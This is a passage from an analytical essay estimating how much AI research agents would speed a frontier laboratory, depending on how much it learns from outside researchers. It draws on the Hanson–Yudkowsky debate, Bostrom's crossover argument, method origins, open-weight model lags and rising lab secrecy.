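Frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models of their time, have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret. Yudkowsky compares such projects to hedge funds, which don't publish their trading strategies. Universities do publish, but few have enough chips to test an idea in a large training run, so a laboratory has to repeat some of their work before it can rely on the result. If outsiders therefore contribute almost nothing, the laboratory produced its past progress by itself, and the workforce behind that progress has grown 51-fold.

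This argument holds only if the secrets last. Hanson argues in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that one project quite rarely keeps a powerful technique secret for long. He is generalising about all technology, and AI could be an exception. But even if every outside idea reached the laboratory six months late, the laboratory would normally still receive as many ideas per year as it would without the delay.

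Outsiders can also do some of the research despite the shortage of chips. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a university could discover most small improvements but could not get the full benefit of a design like the Transformer.

Past growth does little to help forecasters choose between the two definitions of L, because they can adjust r to fit either. If efficiency and laboratory staff both triple every year, r is 1. If L is instead the whole community, and it grows by, say, 30% a year while efficiency triples, r is 4.2. In a 2008 post included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky warned that several theories can fit the same history and still make different predictions.

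### When outsiders count in part

Outsiders' work is probably neither useless to a laboratory nor as useful as its own. A simple formula allows for anything in between:

effective effort = n + s(N − n)

Here n is the size of the team and N is the size of the community, including the team. The spillover share, s, is the fraction of outsiders' research effort that the team can use, through publications, released models or hired staff. If s is 0, only the team counts, and if s is 1, everyone counts equally.

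With s = 0.1, the laboratory in the example starts with an effective effort of 2,000 + 0.1 × 48,000 = 6,800 researchers. The agents raise this 15.7-fold, to 106,800. With λ = 0.5, the pace rises by a factor of √15.7, or about 4.0.

| Spillover share s | Effective effort before | Effective effort after | Increase in effort | Increase in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 102,000 | 51× | 7.1× |
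| 0.01 | 2,480 | 102,480 | 41× | 6.4× |
| 0.1 | 6,800 | 106,800 | 15.7× | 4.0× |
| 0.5 | 26,000 | 126,000 | 4.8× | 2.2× |
| 1 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 3× | 1.7× |

Even a small spillover share matters, because there are so many outsiders. When s is about 0.04, they contribute as much as the laboratory's own staff. When s is 0.14, the pace rises 3.5-fold, which is halfway between the extremes on a logarithmic scale. Counting only the team is therefore justified only if nearly all outside research is useless to a frontier laboratory.

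This choice matters more when λ is higher. With λ = 0.3, the pace rises 3.3-fold if only the team counts and 1.4-fold if the whole community does. With λ = 0.75, it rises 19-fold or 2.3-fold. Someone who thinks extra researchers hardly help can almost ignore the choice, but a useful forecast with a high λ depends on it.

The effect of s also depends on the size of the new workforce. If the laboratory gained only 2,000 researcher-equivalents, its pace would rise by 41% at s = 0 and by just 2% at s = 1. If it gained the 20 million that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, its pace would rise 100-fold at s = 0 and 20-fold at s = 1. This assumes that λ stays at 0.5 for such a large workforce, which is doubtful. Counting the whole community therefore leaves little gain from a modest expansion, but a sufficiently large one would still speed up the laboratory greatly.

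Laboratories compete hard for experts, which is also a reason to doubt that s is close to 1. If it were, the formula implies that a researcher would be almost as useful to a laboratory while working at a university, and the laboratory would gain little by hiring one. This doesn't show that s is small, because laboratories may partly want people who can understand and apply outside ideas.

### How many researchers there are

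The 2,000 and 50,000 in the example are round numbers chosen to illustrate the formula. Chan and colleagues say only that the largest laboratories employ thousands of researchers. Total headcounts, such as Anthropic's 5,300 and the 8,000 that OpenAI planned for the end of 2026, give only an upper limit. Author lists are no more precise, because companies have different rules about whom to credit.

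The whole field is even harder to count, because someone has to decide where it ends. Chan and colleagues point out that a count of published authors is too low if the boundary is narrow and too high if it is broad. Such a count also gives a student with one paper the same weight as a full-time researcher, and it misses people whose employers don't let them publish, who may be doing the most relevant work.

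An estimate of r depends only on growth, so a badly drawn boundary barely affects it if the number of researchers grows at the same rate inside and outside the boundary. Here the number of researchers itself matters. At s = 1, the 100,000 researcher-equivalents would make progress 3.3 times as fast if the field had 10,000 researchers, but only 10% faster if it had 500,000. At s = 0, the size of the field makes no difference.

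Yudkowsky argues that any headcount greatly exaggerates how much thinking humanity can apply to a scientific problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he starts from a crude estimate that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ operations per second, but says that very little of this goes towards the problem. Most people aren't scientists, and most scientists work on something else. Some of the rest make no important progress, and those who do spend only part of their day on research. They need many years of schooling and have to explain their ideas to each other in words. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as civilisation devotes to the relevant problems.

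He does not estimate the total loss. His argument is strong against comparing an AI project with the raw computing power of seven billion brains, but much weaker against comparing it with other researchers. A laboratory's own staff also sleep, go to meetings and spend years in school, and if they lose the same share of their potential as researchers elsewhere, the ratio of N to n stays the same. These inefficiencies would favour counting only the team if they affected outsiders more than the laboratory's staff. The estimate of 100,000 researcher-equivalents should also already allow for agents' ability to work all night.

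### What the formula leaves out

A project's advantage over its rivals depends on how much they learn from it. Suppose a rival has 2,000 researchers and no agents, and can use a tenth of the work that the project's agents and everyone else do. The agents raise the rival's effective effort from 6,800 to 16,800, so it progresses 1.6 times as fast as before. The project speeds up 4.0 times and is therefore 2.5 times as fast as its rival. At s = 1, both speed up 1.7 times, and the project gains no advantage. If the project keeps its own work secret but still reads what others publish, it can be four times as fast as the rival.

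The spillover share would also fall as the project pulled ahead. At four times its normal pace, a laboratory makes two years' progress in six months, so it will already have made many of the discoveries that outsiders publish. At s = 0.1, losing outsiders' help would hardly slow it down, because they provide less than 5% of its effective effort once the agents have arrived. Outsiders matter here mainly because they contributed so much to the earlier pace.

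The formula treats all 50,000 researchers as one group. Suppose instead that they work in 25 secret laboratories with 2,000 people each. If all 25 make the same discoveries, no laboratory would learn anything new from the others' notes. Each laboratory's progress would then depend on its own staff, and the agents would make it 7.1 times as fast even at s = 1.

If the 25 laboratories never repeat each other's discoveries, their results add up. The agents crowd only the laboratory they join, which becomes 7.1 times as productive, while the other 24 continue as before. A laboratory that learned from all 25 would then progress only 25% faster. The 1.7-fold increase at s = 1 therefore assumes that laboratories repeat some of each other's discoveries, but not all.

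Independent laboratories probably try more varied ideas than an equally large group under one management, because their leaders disagree about what will work. A project could imitate this by dividing its 100,000 researcher-equivalents into 50 separate teams. If the teams were as independent as those 25 laboratories, total progress would triple instead of rising by 25%. Teams of copies of one model would probably overlap more than the laboratories do. But dividing up agents that run the same model can still help, as it did in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

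### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom on one project against the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the best-known argument about whether one project could outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that "fast" meant weeks or hours, and that the resulting AI would be far more intelligent than anything else in existence.

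Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to invent tools that help it invent better tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team improve its own tools. In 1968 Engelbart's group showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The group had understood the potential of computers years before almost anyone else, but it did not become radically more productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the group broke up.

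Hanson thinks Engelbart failed because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and not because he had missed some key insight. In the formula, Engelbart's n was tiny compared with s(N − n).

But Engelbart's researchers still had the same brains after they got better tools. An AI system that improved its own thinking could gain much more from each round of improvement. Yudkowsky put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output improves its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

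Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Hanson's list included how easily information leaks, how many standards competitors share, how much they need each other's products, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added more factors, but the two disagreed about how these factors would apply to AI.

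Yudkowsky thought improvements would stay inside one project because AI programs had such different designs. In 2008, a programmer could download a dataset or copy a well-known algorithm, but couldn't take what one program had learned and put it into another. He also thought AI systems able to understand and trade improvements in AI theory would already be very sophisticated, so rapid self-improvement might well begin before they could share much.

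Hanson argued from earlier jumps in the world economy's growth rate. Farming and industry gave their pioneers a much smaller advantage than humans had over chimpanzees, mainly, he thought, because information had become much harder to contain. He expected the next jump to be worldwide unless the new barriers to sharing were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

By 2013, Yudkowsky had moved slightly towards Hanson's position. He acknowledged that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he no longer considered a global process with many competing AI projects completely unthinkable. He still leaned towards a single winner because he expected AI systems to gain so much from improving themselves. In his deliberately extreme example, one discovery leads to superintelligence within five seconds, too soon for any rival to make the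 same discovery. A week's lead could also be decisive if progress became fast enough.

Most leading language models use some form of the Transformer, which counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that rival projects would have incompatible designs. Human researchers can also carry ideas between laboratories, so the AI systems themselves don't have to exchange anything.

In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, Hanson also argued that the overall design of an AI system had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research. The 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer suggests that design can matter far more than that. But Google published the Transformer and its rivals adopted it, so the design did not keep Google permanently ahead. A laboratory that made a similar discovery today might not publish it.

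The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes how a single project could come to outweigh the rest of the world. He defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as

rate of growth = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort can come from the system itself, from the project building it and from the rest of the world. The "crossover" is the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

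*Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, outlines his argument that effort to improve AI increases once it reaches human level, while recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it, probably stays the same or falls. In his account, the system then takes minutes to years to reach the crossover, where it contributes most of the effort itself, and effort accelerates as its ability grows.

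*Superintelligence 6* also includes an objection to the step before the crossover. People may well put more effort into a promising project, but that doesn't mean the project will grow large enough to rival the world as a source of useful contributions. Many projects attract more effort without getting near that size, and the book doesn't indicate how large the increase would have to be.

In the example, the spillover formula puts the crossover roughly where the agents do more work than 2,000 researchers if s is 0, 6,800 if s is 0.1, or 50,000 if s is 1. Chan and colleagues' lowest estimate of the AI workforce OpenAI could run is 2 million, 40 times the highest of these thresholds. Their estimate depends on AI systems matching expert researchers at today's running costs, and OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to free up all the computing power for research. Under those conditions,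 one company's agents could do more research than all the humans in the field combined.

That would not necessarily put one project ahead of the world, because its rivals could run agents too. If five laboratories with 2,000 researchers each gained 100,000 researcher-equivalents at the same time and shared nothing, all five would progress 7.1 times as fast, and none would gain on the others.

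## How knowledge and advantage move between laboratories and the wider community

A laboratory's gain from expanding its workforce depends on how much of its progress comes from outsiders, which nobody has measured directly. The available evidence covers who builds the largest models, where the methods used in them came from, and how quickly rivals catch up with a leader.

### From universities to companies

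Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models, measured by number of parameters, in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) measured models by training computation instead and found the same change. Among the quarter of models that used the most computation for their time, academic laboratories built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s.

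The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute HAI, counts "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many citations. In 2025, companies released 87 of the 95 notable models (92%), and universities released one. This doesn't mean that companies have lost ground since 2021, because a model can be notable without being large.

Money explains much of the shift of AI research from universities to companies. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* reports that American government agencies other than the Department of Defense gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research in 2021. Google spent as much on DeepMind alone in 2019. By 2023, about 70% of people with a doctorate in AI took jobs in companies, up from 20% two decades earlier.

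A sector's share of AI models does not measure its share of the ideas behind them. Among AI papers published in 2024 whose authors' employers are known, universities wrote 68% and companies wrote 11.5%. Most papers make no difference to frontier models, so these figures probably exaggerate what universities contribute.

Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Companies were still releasing nearly all the notable models, so it is more likely that they published fewer of their best ideas than that they had fewer good ones. The six can't include every paper with company authors, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 100.

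The companies are also rivals rather than one team. OpenAI released the most notable models in 2025, with 19, while other companies released 68. Someone who ignored universities would still have to estimate how much OpenAI learns from those companies.

### One large experiment or many small ones

In an email dated 12 June 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave an early explanation of why universities were falling behind. The email appears in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). The lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI made many of the company's early emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* explains that some came out through the court and OpenAI released others itself.

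Sutskever wrote that a laboratory can use a cluster of machines to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. He thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In the past, nobody knew how to make many machines work efficiently on one training run. Google's only advantage at the time was that it could run more experiments, which he considered minor, so an academic laboratory could compete with it.

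Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, a university has 50, and each experiment occupies one machine for a week. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the company's best result each week is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the university's is 2.2. The university has a twentieth of the machines but makes about 70% as much progress each week.

Now suppose that the important experiments need 1,000 machines for a week. The university's machines would take 20 weeks to run each one. In a year the company can run 52 experiments, each building on the last, while the university can finish only two.

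By 2017 several groups had learned to combine hundreds of chips. Sutskever estimated in an email that a laboratory could now run an experiment 100 times as big as one machine could run in about the same time, and that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wrote that breakthroughs had always come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He thought that if experiments take longer, researchers find it hard to keep everything in their heads and improve on the last attempt. The size of the cluster therefore limits which breakthroughs are possible.

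The 95% figure is an impression rather than a measurement. Within two months, Sutskever was asking for ten times as many chips. In February 2016 he had told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive clusters were less important. Even in the second of the 2017 emails, he wanted OpenAI to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, because a shortage of smart people to try out ideas was holding it back.

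The timing supports him, since Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams made up only of company researchers have dominated large models since 2017. But the Transformer paper, which appeared online on the same day as his first email, is a partial counterexample. Its eight authors trained the larger version on eight chips in three and a half days, which many universities could have afforded. Universities lacked the money for the much larger training runs where the design turned out to be most valuable.

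### Where important methods came from

The Transformer relies on attention, which lets a model give more weight to the words most relevant to the one it is processing. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention three years before the Transformer to improve machine translation. The table lists the origins of attention and some other methods in modern language models.

| Method | What it does | Year | Authors | Where they worked |
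|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each input | 1991 | 4 | MIT and the University of Toronto |
| Attention | Weights the most relevant words | 2014 | 3 | Universities in Montreal and Bremen |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 2016 | 3 | University of Toronto, one also at Google |
| Mixture of experts at large scale | Applies the 1991 idea to very large language models | 2017 | 7 | Mostly Google |
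| Transformer | Replaces step-by-step reading with attention | 2017 | 8 | Mostly Google |
| Multi-query attention | Reduces the memory that attention needs | 2019 | 1 | Google |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the order of words | 2021 | 6 | Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention by moving less data around the chip | 2022 | 5 | Stanford and the University at Buffalo |

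All these teams were small, but the ones at Google had access to the company's chips and colleagues. The list includes only successes, so it doesn't show that small teams usually succeed. It also leaves out the engineers who later made each method work in a frontier model.

Sanderson and colleagues found three techniques useful even in small training runs: layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention. Two came from universities and the third from a company far from the frontier. The Transformer and multi-query attention, which Josephson describes as useful mainly in large models, both came from Google. This pattern fits Sutskever's argument, although five methods are too few to prove it.

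Many of the ideas behind companies' advances came from universities and public laboratories, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* points out. But some of these ideas are too old to show that a company's laboratory depends on researchers working elsewhere today. Mixture of experts was 26 years old when Google's researchers applied it to large language models, and DeepSeek used it again in 2024.

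FlashAttention is better evidence of that, because it spread quickly. PyTorch, a widely used program for building AI models, included it within about ten months.

Companies also borrow from each other. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) traced the methods used in the ten largest language models to several companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Baidu.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable problems rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is right, for example in mathematics. Its inventor is harder to name. In 2022 four researchers at Stanford and Google trained a model on whichever of its own solutions reached the correct answer. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning, but did not publish the method. Two months later, 23 researchers, mainly at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington,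 published a version and gave it its current name. DeepSeek described its own version in January 2025. Several groups seem to have been close to the same idea, so the field would probably have had it soon even without any one of them.

### How long a lead lasts

Most studies of how fast rivals catch up compare closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. Its researchers Edwards and Emberson repeated the analysis in May 2026, and Epoch AI now puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

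For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. Their test was lenient, counting an open-weight model as caught up unless it was worse in more than 95% of statistical simulations. When they instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. The model scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had come out five months earlier. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind the frontier when it was released.

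Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models* compared scores on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The difference may arise because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. The longer lag could also be partly an error, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

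| Comparison of open-weight and closed models | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Nine public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Computer security | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |

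The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a shorter lag, with the open-weight GLM-5.2 matching an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. This comparison uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

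The true lag may be longer than any of these figures, because companies don't always release their best models. Most leading open-weight models come from companies with large computing clusters of their own, so all of the studies measure how fast rival companies catch up rather than how fast universities do.

Whether Chinese models have caught up with American ones can depend on the test. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index in that period was American. Stanford HAI, however, reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025.

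Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous computer-security capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American models on important tests. But those tests were not specifically about security, and Epoch AI later found that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 7 months in that area, which is consistent with Amodei's estimate.

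### How followers stay so close

Even ten months is a short lag for companies that spend so much less than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's research effort, both triple their effort every year, and neither learns from the other. If both are on a steady growth path, the standard equation implies that the follower's algorithms are as good as the leader's were when the leader's effort was a tenth of its present size. That was

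ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years ago

This result doesn't depend on λ or on how fast efficiency grows. If the follower had as many researchers as the leader and lacked only computing power, its research effort would be about a fifth of the leader's (using Ho and Whitfill's 67% weight for computing power). Its algorithms would still be 1.4 years behind, and its models would be further behind because its training runs would be smaller.

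So either the followers' researchers are much better than the leaders' or, more plausibly, the followers get a lot of help. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's effort, the spillover formula gives a lag of four months if it can use 65% of the leader's work and nine months if it can use 35%. These estimates are rough because new companies may not be on a steady growth path and test scores measure more than algorithms.

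Some of that help may come from distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies want their government to regulate the practice. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation replaces part of an expensive search for better methods with cheaper learning from an existing model, and closes the last part of the gap between a strong model and the frontier. This is the opinion of an investor in technology companies, not a measurement. Sequoia also credits Chinese laboratories with excellent researchers, plenty of computing power and strong models of their own.

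A follower can use distillation to get close to the leader, but would struggle to overtake it by this method alone. The leader gains nothing from being distilled. If distillation explains most of why followers lag by so little, the short lag reflects their dependence on the leader and is little evidence that the leader depends on them.

Followers have also made discoveries. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes the difference to better algorithms, including a form of attention that needs less memory. Because DeepSeek published its methods, the leading laboratories could use them too.

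Staff who change jobs can take knowledge with them even when their employers publish nothing. Sutskever worked at Google before he helped found OpenAI, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. If a laboratory tried 100 ideas and only one worked, a former employee who remembers which one can save a rival the other 99 experiments, even without bringing any code. Knowledge that moves this way rarely leaves a public record, so it is hard to say how much of rivals' catching up it explains.

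Companies can also catch up by buying more chips, because a larger training run improves a model even with the same algorithms. This helps explain how a rich latecomer such as Musk's xAI could catch up, but not how MiniMax and Zhipu AI stay close to the leaders with much less computing power.

### What laboratories have stopped publishing

Frontier laboratories have become more secretive since 2023. In March of that year, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training method and computation out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

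Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open for four. In 2020, about as many models had open training code as had unreleased code. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary by Fudan University.

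These figures measure how much companies disclose about their models, not how many of their ideas reach other researchers. A company can publish its main idea without releasing the code, or reveal that an idea works without explaining it. When OpenAI released o1-preview, everyone could see that a model got better at mathematics by reasoning at length. DeepSeek R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores 4.3 months later, although OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1-preview.

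Secrecy probably lasts longer for improvements that users can't see. A method that halves the cost of training doesn't change the finished model's answers, so rivals may not know it exists. Amodei has written that every frontier company regularly discovers improvements of this kind. Most reduce the necessary computation by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a very few by about 10. How much this secrecy slows the field depends on how often the companies make the same discoveries independently.

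A leading laboratory can stay ahead even if its ideas spread. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, distinguishes between a company's control over the knowledge it produces and its control over the specialised infrastructure a competitor would need. For example, a rival that knew exactly how Google had trained its best model would still need enough chips to do the same.

### Whether secrecy makes the largest team the better yardstick

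A laboratory that keeps its research secret affects what its rivals learn, but it can still learn as much from them. If OpenAI published nothing and everyone else published everything, OpenAI would depend on outsiders as much as before. The size of its own staff becomes a better measure of how many researchers contribute to its progress only when the others become secretive too.

The leading American companies all publish less than they used to, but universities and many Chinese companies still publish. University researchers can also keep working with powerful models as long as some developers release them. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues found that after Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers about BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Open-weight models now give university researchers the same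 opportunity.

Secrecy can make AI agents seem more valuable to a laboratory even though it slows the laboratory down. In the earlier example, a laboratory has 2,000 of the world's 50,000 researchers. Suppose that secrecy halves the spillover share from 0.1 to 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the laboratory slows down by 20%. If it then gains AI agents that do the work of 100,000 researchers, its pace rises 4.9-fold instead of 4.0-fold. The multiple is larger only because the laboratory was slower before the agents arrived, and the laboratory still ends up about 1% slower than it would have been without the secrecy.

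Forecasters therefore have good reason to give a laboratory's own staff more weight than they deserved before 2023, when laboratories were less secretive, but not to ignore everyone else. Thousands of university researchers can still contribute to methods that can be tested on a few chips. When a method shows its value only in large training runs, the relevant outsiders are a few rival companies, whose discoveries may reach the laboratory months late or not at all. Estimates of r that use data from before 2023 reflect much more sharing between laboratories, so they may not apply to a forecast that counts only one laboratory's staff.

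A laboratory could provide much better evidence from its own records. It could list every change between its last two models and note whether each came from its existing staff, a new employee, a rival's product or an outside paper. It would also need to record how old each paper was.
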